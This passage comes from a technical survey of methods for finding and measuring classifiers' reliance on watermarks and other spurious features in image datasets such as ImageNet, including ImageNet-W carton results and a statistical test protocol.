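Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 components with the most variance in each ImageNet class and made a picture of each. They started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximize the component's contribution. This works only with an adversarially robust network, one trained on images with small changes designed to mislead it, because an ordinary network produces noise that people can't interpret. For each class, they kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class.

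A machine-learning researcher looked at each component's picture, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps of all six. They marked the component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class's object, all five training images contained it, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. A second person checked the 337 marked components, and 322 remained, across 230 classes.

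One component of "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of that class's training images. To test whether a feeder alone was enough for the network to predict "hummingbird", the researchers ranked the 9 million photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by this component. They checked the top 625 that the robust network classified as hummingbirds and kept those with no hummingbird in them that three ordinary networks also classified as hummingbirds. This left 77 images, many of red flowers, and the researchers found more pictures of feeders on Flickr. Some of these showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still predicted "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. The same search for "freight car", where the spurious feature was graffiti, found 179 images.

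These photographs are unedited, so editing can't explain the errors. But the researchers chose them because the networks got them wrong, so they show that the error happens but not how often. The agreement of the ordinary networks is more useful to a developer, because it means that a search with a robust network, which is right on only 57% of ImageNet's test images, can reveal shortcuts in far more accurate networks trained on the same data.

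None of the published examples is a watermark. The method also favours features that can trigger a class on their own, so it could miss a watermark that changes the prediction only when the classifier is unsure. An earlier search, Salient ImageNet, examined single units instead of components and accepted any spurious feature. It found 630 in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder.

### Turning a pepper into an apple

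A visual counterfactual is a version of an image, changed as little as possible, that a classifier assigns to a different class. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, set a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change and searched within it for the image with the highest probability of a target class $k$:

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^d} \log p(k \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5} \le \epsilon$$

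Here $x_0$ is the original image and $x_i$ is the value of one pixel. The exponent determines how much less of the limit a change uses when it is spread over many pixels. Spreading a total change of 1 evenly over 100 pixels, instead of making it in one, uses a tenth as much of the limit with an exponent of 2, about a fifth as much with 1.5, and the same amount with 1. With an exponent of 2, the search altered backgrounds all over the image. With 1, it gave single pixels unnatural colours. The researchers chose 1.5, which kept most changes on the object.

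They used this search to turn pictures of other things into "granny smith", ImageNet's class for green apples. The changed images consistently contained shapes like lettering. For example, the robust network classified one photograph as a bell pepper with 95% probability. After the search changed the image, it had text-like marks and the network classified it as a granny smith with 94% probability. Apples rarely have writing on them, so Boreiko and colleagues checked the class's training images by hand. Of 1,300 images, 90 had a watermark, and 53 of those watermarks were from the photo agency iStockphoto.

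They then put an imitation of the iStockphoto mark on the original pepper photograph, and the network called it a granny smith with 65% probability. Putting the mark on every test image had these effects (in per cent):

| Network | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, granny smith | Recall, granny smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5 → 50.4 | 61.1 → 43.8 | 73.3 → 70.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 93.3 → 83.3 |
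| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra images | 86.6 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 68.3 | 93.3 → 93.3 |

These percentages fit whole numbers of images if the test set had 30 granny smiths. In that case, the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 3 images as granny smiths without the mark and 22 with it, and EfficientNet-B7 went from 3 to 13. The loss of precision looks large because the class is small. If the other classes also had 30 images each, the mark changed ResNet-50's prediction to "granny smith" for about 20 of 30,000 images.

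Part of the drop in overall accuracy has nothing to do with apples, because the mark's lines also resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". A developer would have to compare the mark with other lettering of the same size to find out how much of the rise in false granny smith predictions is due to this particular mark. Boreiko and colleagues also suggest that the 300 million extra images used for EfficientNet-B7 contain the same watermarks. That may be true, but the network also learned from ImageNet, whose marked apples could be enough to explain the result.

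Counterfactuals do not require any images of the target class, so they suit someone who has a model but not its training data, provided the model is adversarially robust. Searches starting from a photograph of a coral reef produced a shark for "tiger shark" but a grid for "white shark". Many training images of white sharks show the bars of a diver's cage. Each counterfactual took five searches of 75 steps, and a person has to look at the results, which are not always informative. In one study, 18 participants judged that 63% of the counterfactuals introduced meaningful features of the target class.

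### Removing one patch at a time

A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so a developer can leave one out without having to fill the hole with grey or black, which could itself change the prediction. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used this to search ImageNet's validation images. Their network divides an image into 196 patches. If $\hat y$ is its confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ its confidence without patch $k$, the patch's influence is

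$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

They then divided the largest influence of any patch outside the object's bounding box, the rectangle annotators had drawn around the object, by the largest influence of any patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means the network depends more on some patch outside the box than on any patch inside it.

They computed this ratio for three networks of the same design, leaving out 11,221 images whose boxes covered nearly the whole image. One network was trained with labels alone, while DINO and MAE were first trained on images without labels.

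| Images | Labels only | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,317 that all three classified correctly | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 12,458 that at least one misclassified | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

In some images with high ratios, the influential patches lay on a watermark. "Granny smith" averaged 5.80 for the network trained on labels alone, the fourth-highest ratio of any class among the misclassified images. This fits the counterfactual result, although a class average cannot show whether watermarks caused it. "Ping-pong ball" and "space bar" also had very high ratios, but for other reasons. The balls are tiny, and pictures of space bars look almost the same as pictures in another class, "typewriter keyboard". A ratio can also be high when no patch matters much. For example, influences of 0.006 outside the box and 0.001 inside it give a ratio of 6.

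The measure can miss a watermark that lies on top of the object. For example, the Chinese characters across the middle of ImageNet's carton pictures would often fall inside the box and count as part of the carton. The measure can also underrate a long watermark, because removing one patch leaves the rest of the text in place. For the network trained on labels alone, removing the most influential patch lowered confidence by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.20 for the top twenty. The search needs a box for every image and 197 runs of the network per image, or about 7.6 million runs for each network in this experiment.

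### A dictionary of strokes

Schnake and colleagues describe each image as a sum of patterns from a dictionary, which can be learned from the data itself. For an image $x$ and patterns $d_j$, their method, DictXAI, finds the amounts $\alpha_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_j \alpha_j d_j - x\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\alpha_j|$$

The first term penalises differences from the image, and the second keeps most amounts at zero, so each image uses only a few patterns. A stripe or signature that recurs in one class can become its own pattern, which a person can look at and recognise.

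The researchers tested the method on 5,000 handwritten digits. In the training images, they watermarked every 6 with a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying positions, or a small signature in the bottom-right corner. They learned a dictionary of 400 patterns from the marked images and removed the patterns whose contributions to the prediction overlapped most with the watermark. They then trained a network on the cleaned images and measured its accuracy on a decorrelated test set, in which 20% of the images had the mark, spread evenly over all ten digits. A network that relied on the mark to identify 6s would make many mistakes on this set.

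| Watermark | Patterns removed at best accuracy | Pixels removed at best accuracy, using LRP | Shortfall of DictXAI from training on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2.8% (about 11) | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% (about 23) | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% (4) | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

These results are better evidence that the dictionary can separate a mark from a digit than that it can find an unknown mark, because the researchers gave every method a mask showing where the watermark was and took the best accuracy over many amounts of removal. The training procedure is also unclear, since the main text describes training a new network from scratch but the supplement describes fine-tuning the old one on cleaned test images. If those images were of the same digits as in the decorrelated set, the accuracies would be too high for all the methods.

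Image size is another obstacle. Schnake and colleagues expect the number of patterns needed to grow very quickly with it, and a typical ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels, while a digit image has 784.

### Counting marks in each class

The obvious way to search without a model is to count the watermarks in each class. Boreiko and colleagues did this by hand for one class of 1,300 images. Checking all of ImageNet this way would take about 360 hours at one second per image. A text detector, a program that finds lettering in pictures, can do most of the counting, but it also finds number plates, shop signs and the names of boats, so a person has to check a sample of the images it flags.

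Here is an invented example with 1,000 images per class, where a person checks 50 flagged images from each:

| Class | Flagged by the detector | Watermarks among 50 checked | Estimated watermarked images | Share of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 500 | 2 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Boat | 300 | 3 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Horse | 240 | 40 | 192 | 19.2% |
| Sheep | 60 | 15 | 18 | 1.8% |

After the check, horses have a watermark about ten times as often as the other classes, although cars look the most suspicious from the detector's results alone. Samples of 50 give only rough estimates, so the true number could be from about 2 to 70 for cars and from about 160 to 215 for horses. But these ranges are so far apart that a larger sample would not change the conclusion.

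The detector will also miss some watermarks, especially faint ones or those in scripts it cannot recognize, so a person should check a sample of the unflagged images. If a sample of 50 unflagged horse images contains no watermarks, up to about 6% of all unflagged horse images could still have one.

The count should also separate different marks. In ImageNet, watermarks appear in several classes, but Boreiko and colleagues thought only "granny smith" had so many watermarks from a single agency. If every class had the same share of watermarked images but each class's images came from a different agency, the totals would show no difference between classes, even though each mark would identify its class.

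### Ranking attributes by utility and detectability

A count can show that a mark is associated with a class, but not whether a network can detect the mark in the pixels. G-AUDIT, the method in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), measures both association and detectability for any attribute that a dataset records, such as a patient's age or the width of the image. It does this before anyone trains a classifier for the actual task.

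An attribute's utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If a tag appears on 200 of 1,000 horse images and 20 of 1,000 car images, the mutual information is 0.07 bits. G-AUDIT also corrects for agreement by chance. A utility this low can still matter, because it is an average over all images, most of which have no tag.

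To measure detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train a small network to predict the attribute from the image, and compute the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. They split the data into parts and test each part with a network trained on the others. A network could guess that an image has a tag by recognising a horse instead of detecting the tag. Where the label determines what the image looks like, they prevent this by training a separate network for each label.

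They applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection, with "malignant" or "benign" as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

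Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about the diagnosis, while age was somewhat informative but hard to detect. Year, height and width were both easy to detect and informative, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers had scaled and cropped all the images to the same size beforehand, so the small networks must have picked up other traces of the original dimensions.

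To estimate how much harm an attribute with a given utility could do, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial watermark in a fixed position and vary how often it agrees with the diagnosis. They train a classifier for each setting and test it on images where the watermark always indicates the wrong diagnosis. When the watermark's utility matched that of the three riskiest attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the artificial watermark is always detectable and always misleading in the test.

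Drenkow and colleagues say that G-AUDIT would automatically reveal shortcuts that researchers had found by hand, such as watermarks on X-rays. But it can only rank attributes that someone has recorded. If the dataset has no column for watermarks, G-AUDIT can at best flag a related attribute, such as the hospital. Text detection can add a column with the text found on each image. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for medical images, identified nearly imperceptible artifacts, so a recorded mark does not have to be conspicuous to be found.

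### Which search to use

The choice depends mainly on what the developer has access to and whether the mark is likely to be text.

| Situation | Where to start | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Detect text, count each mark by class, and add the results to a G-AUDIT ranking | Cannot show whether a given classifier uses the mark |
| Model only | Make visual counterfactuals if the model is robust; otherwise, feed it images of text in several scripts and see which scores rise | Needs a guess about the mark if the model is not robust |
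| Data and model | Count marks first, then look for components with a robust network trained on the same data; for a transformer, also remove patches if the images have boxes | Rare marks, and marks on every image of a class |
| Unknown kind of mark | Look at components and counterfactuals, or learn a dictionary if the images are small | Needs a person to recognise the mark in the results |

If there is no model to examine and the mark could be a border or a wordless logo, the best substitute is a record of where each image came from. A developer can run G-AUDIT on that record and then look through images from the sources most closely tied to one class. In PASCAL VOC, this would have led to the single website that supplied all the tagged horses.

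## Measuring reliance by adding and removing the mark: the ImageNet carton class

Searching a model or its training data can reveal a suspicious watermark, but not how many predictions depend on it. To measure this, a developer has to add the mark to many images, or remove it, and count the predictions that change. The largest experiment of this kind concerns "carton", ImageNet's class for cardboard boxes.

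### Marked in training, unmarked in validation

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. The text names carton factories or their contact people, so the researchers suspect that the correlation comes from sellers marking pictures of their goods on the web. None of the 50 carton images in ImageNet's validation set has such a watermark. ResNet-50 classified 48% of those 50 images correctly, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes.

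The PASCAL VOC test images, by contrast, carried the same tags as the training images. A second test set that Schnake and colleagues built for their digits also matched the training data, with the mark on every 6. The carton class shows how much a shared mark can raise a test score. Adding a Chinese watermark to the validation cartons increased the share that ResNet-50 recognised from 48% to 88%. If half of them had carried the mark from the start, its score on the class would have been about $0.5 \times 88 + 0.5 \times 48 = 68\%$. With 70% marked, it would have been 76%, the same as the average class, and the score would have given no one a reason to investigate.

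The low score is weak evidence by itself, because some classes are harder than others. The training and validation cartons also seem to differ in more than the watermark. If 10% of all the collected cartons had been marked and the organisers had split them at random, the chance that all 50 validation cartons would be unmarked would have been $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. Li and colleagues do not say how many training cartons are marked, but if it is more than a few per cent, the two sets probably came from partly different sources. ResNet-50 might then do badly on the validation cartons because the boxes or the photographs are unfamiliar. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) discuss differences between training and validation images, along with wrong labels, for ImageNet in general in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*. Changing only the watermark in a picture avoids these complications.

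### Building ImageNet-W

Li and colleagues added the same watermark to all 50,000 validation images and called the result ImageNet-W. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in white at half opacity, so each pixel it covers moves about halfway to white. On the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the six characters are each 36 pixels high and run from the left edge across nearly the full width, a little above the middle. The strip they occupy makes up about 15% of the image's area, although the thin strokes cover much less. The researchers released only the program that adds the watermark, which developers can run on any copy of the validation set.

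They measured reliance in two ways:

$$\text{IN-W Gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{marked}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unmarked}} \quad \text{(all classes)}$$

$$\text{Carton Gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{marked}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unmarked}} \quad \text{(cartons only)}$$

Both gaps should be close to zero for a network that does not rely on the watermark. A network that uses the watermark as evidence of a carton should have a negative IN-W Gap, because it misclassifies other objects as cartons, and a positive Carton Gap, because it correctly classifies cartons that it misses without the watermark. Higher accuracy on cartons is therefore a sign of reliance on the watermark.

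### Results by network

These are some of the results from 2022 and 2023. CLIP is a network trained to match web images with their captions. It was used "zero-shot", meaning that it assigned each image the class whose name fitted best, without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy, unmarked (%) | IN-W Gap (points) | Rise in mean probability of "carton", all images (points) | Carton Gap (points) |
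|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +7.56 | +40 |
| RegNet-32gf | ImageNet | 80.8 | −14.1 | +3.74 | +32 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9 | −8.7 | +1.20 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +0.43 | +30 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 3.6 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 88.5 | −3.1 | +0.35 | +18 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web images | 76.5 | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
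| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million images | 72.7 | −4.9 | +0.03 | +12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion images | 77.9 | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |

Every network became less accurate overall but more accurate on cartons. The published average drop of 10.7 points covers the 19 networks in the main comparison, seven of which are versions of ResNet-50, the worst-affected design. Across all 32 networks in the paper's appendix, the average drop is 9.1 points and the average Carton Gap is +25.

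The two gaps rank the networks differently. ViT-L/16 lost less than a quarter as much accuracy as ResNet-50, but its Carton Gap was nearly as large. The Carton Gap is also limited by a network's starting accuracy on cartons. ResNet-50 started with 24 of the 50 cartons right, so it could gain at most 26 images, or 52 points, while a network that started at 80% could gain at most 20 points. A small Carton Gap may therefore mean that a network relies little on the watermark or that it already recognised cartons well.

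CLIP's Carton Gap was surprising because CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found watermarked pictures of cartons in LAION, the public collection of web images used to train two of the three versions above, and suggest that CLIP learned the association there.

Networks trained more recently on ImageNet still have the shortcut, as expected given that the training images are the same. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, trained two small vision transformers from scratch, three times each. The average IN-W Gap was −10.0 for ViT-S/16 and −8.3 for DeiT-S, and both had a Carton Gap of +28.7.

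There is less evidence on larger recent models. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes ImageNet-W in its tests of DINOv2, CLIP and the related model SigLIP. Its results are not directly comparable with the table because it adapts ImageNet-W to test methods for removing a concept from a network's internal representation of an image, and it uses small new classifiers trained on top of the networks. There appear to be no published ImageNet-W results for the leading multimodal models of 2026.

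### Where the lost predictions went

Based on the probabilities in the table, the IN-W Gap is probably not the share of images that the watermark caused ResNet-50 to classify as cartons, and it is almost certainly not that share for CLIP.

Suppose a network gives "carton" a probability of at least $q$ on a share $s$ of the images. Its mean probability of "carton" over all images, $\bar p$, is then at least $qs$, so

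$$s \le \frac{\bar p}{q}$$

For ResNet-50 on the marked images, $\bar p$ is 0.07% plus 7.56 points, or 7.63%. The network can therefore have given "carton" a probability above 50% on at most 15.3% of the images. If the whole 26.7-point drop in accuracy came from images newly classified as "carton", the network's average confidence in those answers could not have exceeded 29%. This is possible, since the top class out of 1,000 can have a probability below 50%, but nearly all of these mistakes would have to be low-confidence. More likely, many of the images were assigned to other classes. For the three CLIP networks, the same calculation gives an average confidence of at most 2.5%, so hardly any of their new errors can be "carton" predictions.

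CLIP's results make more sense if the watermark adds only a little to the logit for "carton". A small addition can change the prediction when the logits for "carton" and, say, "crate" are close, but not when the image shows a goldfish. This would help explain why real cartons, which make up only 0.1% of the validation images, account for about half of the small overall rise in the probability of "carton" for the CLIP network trained on 400 million LAION images.

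Something else must have caused the rest of the drop. The strokes may hide details of the object, or look like parts of other things, as the lines of the imitation iStockphoto mark did. A network may also respond badly to any sharp, pale pattern that was rare in training. In line with this, *Back to the Source* (2022) treats the watermark as an ordinary image corruption. It reports 47.4% accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-W, close to the 49.4% that Li and colleagues found. Chinese text may also be a shortcut for classes other than "carton".

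Overlays without text can also lower accuracy substantially. *Seeing Through the Mask* (2024) puts masks of circles, diamonds or squares over images from ten ImageNet classes. At 20% opacity, the masks lowered a ResNet's accuracy by 36 to 64 points, depending on the shape, and lowered the accuracy of ViT-H, a large vision transformer, by 5 to 21 points. The masks are not matched to the watermark, so we can infer little about ImageNet-W from the size of these drops. But the ResNet was affected more than ViT-H, as it was on ImageNet-W, even though the masks offered no shortcut. Some of the difference between ResNet-50 and the transformers in the table may therefore come from ResNet-50 being more fragile in general. Watermarks can also interfere with tasks other than classification. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025) reports varying degrees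 of interference in four models answering questions about documents.

Li and colleagues came close to running a control when they tried other texts on ResNet-50:

| Text of the watermark | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.64 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" | −12.30 | +34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.79 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.39 | +8 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.12 | +22 |
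| Latin alphabet, a to l | −5.54 | +4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.66 | +18 |

They conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content, and suggest that simpler shapes explain the smaller effects. That explanation seems right for the overall drop in accuracy, since the Chinese numbers, which have few strokes, lowered accuracy no more than English text did. It fits the Carton Gap less well. The Chinese numbers and the Latin alphabet lowered overall accuracy by about the same amount, but the numbers gained nine more cartons. The Japanese text lowered overall accuracy the least and still gained nine cartons, while the Arabic text lowered it more and gained two. ResNet-50 therefore seems to associate East Asian writing in particular with cartons, while its loss of accuracy on other images seems to depend more on how heavily the text covers them.

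None of these texts is a proper control for the original, because they differ from it in the number and thickness of strokes as well as in script. A neutral overlay should cover the same number of pixels, in the same place and with the same contrast. One option is to cut the strip of text into small tiles and shuffle them, which keeps the amount of white but creates new broken edges. Another is to turn the characters upside down, which keeps the edges but may leave enough of the original pattern for the network to recognise. Using both is sensible because their weaknesses are different. If $a_0$, $a_c$ and $a_m$ are the accuracies without an overlay, with the control and with the mark, then

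$$a_m - a_0 = (a_m - a_c) + (a_c - a_0)$$

The last term is the effect of covering the image with something. Only the first term, $a_m - a_c$, can be due to this particular mark.

An evaluation should also count predictions class by class. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) adds a watermark to every image of a test set and tabulates the true classes against the predicted ones. The watermark acted as a strong shortcut, pushing the prediction towards "rook" whenever it was present. A general loss of accuracy would instead scatter the mistakes over many classes.

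### Other classes that respond to Chinese text

"Carton" is probably not the only class affected. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked at all 1,000 outputs of 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They took 1,000 sample images, removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four marked copies of each of the remaining 998, one for each type of symbol (Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters, and Arabic numerals). Each mark had seven symbols, drawn at random from the script's 20 most common characters or from the ten digits, and placed in a random position.

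For each output, they asked how well its value separates marked images from unmarked ones. If $f$ is the logit of one class, $x_j$ an unmarked image and $x_i^+$ a marked one, the AUC is

$$A = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^+) > f(x_j)\big]$$

with ties counting as half. This is the share of all pairs in which the marked image has the higher logit. An output that ignores the mark has $A = 0.5$. A value near 1 means that the mark raises the logit, and a value near 0 means that it lowers it. Since both are signs of a response, the researchers used

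$$d = \max(A,\, 1-A)$$

The outputs distinguished images with Chinese text from images without text much better than they did for the other three scripts. The classes that responded to Chinese included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has any natural connection with writing. For the other scripts, the most responsive classes included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is arguably a core feature. Chinese text also consistently lowered the logits of some classes. Nearly all the networks had sensitive outputs, and GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, had as many as 285.

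Bykov and colleagues attribute these responses to spurious correlations in ImageNet. This is plausible for goods that online sellers photograph, but their test measures only how the networks respond, so it can't confirm that the correlations exist in the data. Counting the watermarks in the training images of monitors and brooms would show whether those classes have more of them than other classes. The other scripts are imperfect controls because Chinese characters tend to have more strokes than Latin letters of the same font size.

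An output can be sensitive to the watermark without changing any predictions. Suppose the logit for "broom" varies between unmarked images with a standard deviation of 2, and the watermark adds 4 to it on every image. If the logits follow a bell curve, $A$ is 0.92, so "broom" counts as highly sensitive. But if the correct class usually leads "broom" by 10, the watermark only reduces that lead to 6, and the prediction stays the same. If the watermark added 4 to every logit, all 1,000 outputs would be sensitive, but neither the ranking nor the probabilities would change, because both depend only on the differences between logits.

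Conversely, the watermark can still affect predictions of a class with a low $d$. If it adds only 0.5 to the logit for "broom", $A$ is 0.57, hardly better than chance, but an image in which "broom" had trailed the top class by 0.3 would now be classified as a broom. The AUC is low because it compares each marked image with unmarked copies of all the other images, and the "broom" logits of different images differ by much more than 0.5. Comparing each image only with its own unmarked copy would show the same rise every time.

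The probing study is therefore best used to list the classes whose predictions may depend on the mark. The next step is to count how many images move into or out of each listed class when the mark is added or removed.

### What fifty cartons can show

The IN-W Gap is calculated from 50,000 images, so the random choice of images shifts it by only a few tenths of a point. The Carton Gap is calculated from 50, so each image changes it by two points, and CLIP's gap of +12 is a net gain of six correctly classified carton images.

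How convincing that is depends on how many cartons changed in each direction. Let $b$ be the number that the network got right only with the mark, and $c$ the number it got right only without it. The gap and its standard error are

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the images that changed. If the mark had no systematic effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, like heads and tails. A Carton Gap of +12 could come from any of these results, among others:

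| Newly right | Newly wrong | Approximate 95% interval for the gap | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +3 to +21 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 to +24 | 11% |
| 12 | 6 | −4 to +28 | 24% |

The published gaps do not show which of these cases occurred, so a Carton Gap of +12 for one network is only suggestive. ResNet-50's gap of +40 is stronger evidence, because even in the least favourable case, with 26 gains and 6 losses, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand times.

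Several CLIP networks had a positive gap, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all classified the same 50 cartons. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images with only ten cartons. With the mark added, ResNet-50 classified seven more cartons correctly. Of the four CLIP networks, two showed no gain, one gained two cartons and one gained three. The two zeros don't contradict the earlier result, because if the mark corrects 12% of cartons and never harms one, there is still a 28% chance of seeing no gain in ten images. The probability of "carton" on these images rose for all four CLIP networks, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Changes in probability are often more informative than a count of correct answers because they also reflect images whose top class stayed the same.

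Retraining the same network can also change its Carton Gap. For van der Wal and colleagues' ViT-S/16, the gap varied by ±6.4 points over three runs, or about three cartons. Their modified version had an average gap 1.7 points smaller, which is less than one carton per run. The spread over runs doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of images, since every run used the same 50.

### A test protocol

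ImageNet-W is a good starting point for a developer's own test, but it has no control overlay, it has too few images of the suspect class, and it only adds the mark and never removes it. The following procedure does both:

1. **Write down the question first.** Name the mark, the suspect class, the positions and opacities to test and the largest effect that would be acceptable. If a search over many classes produced the suspect, use different images for the test. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 would look suspicious by chance.
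2. **Choose images that the classifier has not seen.** This applies to the underlying picture as well as the marked version. Clark and colleagues made sure that a cat in the training set did not turn up in any version of the test set.
3. **Make three copies of each unmarked image:** one without an overlay, one with the mark and one with the control. If each class has its own mark, as in the datasets that *MiMu* describes, also put the marks on images of the other classes.
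4. **Remove the mark from images that came with it.** New pictures from the same source are best, because the classifier may have memorised the training images. Fill the gap from the surrounding pixels, and as a control, erase and fill an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture.
5. **Report each group separately,** with the number of images that changed in each direction. Include the classes that gained predictions, and repeat the test on several training runs if the aim is to judge a training method rather than one finished classifier.

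Here is what the results of step 3 might look like, with invented figures for 500 cartons and 1,000 images of other things:

| Measure | No overlay | Control | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartons labelled "carton" | 62% | 58% | 81% |
| Other images labelled "carton" | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Other images labelled correctly | 80% | 74% | 71% |

The mark lowers accuracy on non-carton images by nine points, but any such overlay would cause six of these. The remaining three match the rise in images wrongly classified as cartons. On real cartons, the mark raises accuracy by 23 points compared with the control. Comparing it with the unmarked images would understate this effect, because covering the picture itself lowers accuracy by four points.

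A classifier should pass only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect is below the acceptable limit. "No statistically significant difference" is a poor criterion because a small test set makes it easy to meet. For example, eight gains and two losses among 50 cartons would meet it, although the true gap could be as large as 24 points.

Suppose the developer decides beforehand that the mark may cause the classifier to label at most 1% of other images "carton". The developer then counts the images that the classifier labels "carton" with the mark but not with the control. If there are none among 50 images, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, so 50 images are too few for any classifier to pass. With 300 images and no such case, the upper limit is about 1%. With 1,000 images, the classifier passes with four cases (an upper limit of 0.9%) but fails with five (just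 over 1%). The classifier in the table has at least 29 such cases and clearly fails.

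## Pretrained models and detectors of AI-made images

Many developers now download a feature extractor that someone else trained, often on images that outsiders cannot inspect, and train only a new last layer on their own pictures. The resulting classifier can respond to a watermark that appears nowhere in the developer's own data.

### What passes to a new classifier

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that the extractor computes for image $x$, and $w$ the weights of the new last layer. Suppose that adding a mark changes the list by $\delta$. The logit then changes by $w \cdot \delta$. If training starts from zero weights, every step adds or subtracts multiples of the training images' lists, so

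$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi(x_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot\delta = \sum_i \alpha_i\;\phi(x_i)\cdot\delta$$

where $\alpha_i$ is positive for images with the label and negative for the others. If the extractor reserves some numbers for text, and these are zero on unmarked images, every product $\phi(x_i)\cdot\delta$ is zero. A classifier trained on unmarked images then ignores the mark. But if an extractor has learned that Chinese text goes with boxes, text may raise the same number as cardboard does. A developer who trains a parcel detector on unmarked photographs will give that number a positive weight, and the detector will respond to Chinese text on a picture of a dog.

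The risk grows when the new data also ties marks to a label. Suppose a mark raises one of the extractor's numbers by $a$. The gradient on that number's weight is $a$ times the sum $\sum_i m_i(p_i - y_i)$ from the horse example, and the resulting weight is multiplied by $a$ again when it acts on a marked image. One training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes a marked image's logit by

$$-\eta\,a^2 \sum_i m_i\,(p_i - y_i)$$

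If one extractor responds three times as strongly to the watermark as another, each training step shifts its logit nine times as far. Long training narrows the difference because a larger weight can make up for a weaker response. However, developers often train the last layer only briefly.

Before building on an extractor, a developer can add the suspect mark to a few hundred unmarked images and compare the average change in $\phi(x)$ with the distance between two class averages. A neutral overlay of the same size serves as a control. The check also requires counting the marks under each label in the new data. A strong response to the mark matters most when these counts are uneven, but even counts don't rule out a problem, as the parcel detector shows.

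### The logo on the garbage trucks

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, three extractors trained without class labels. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to produce similar lists of numbers for two altered copies of the same photograph, made by cropping it and changing its colours.

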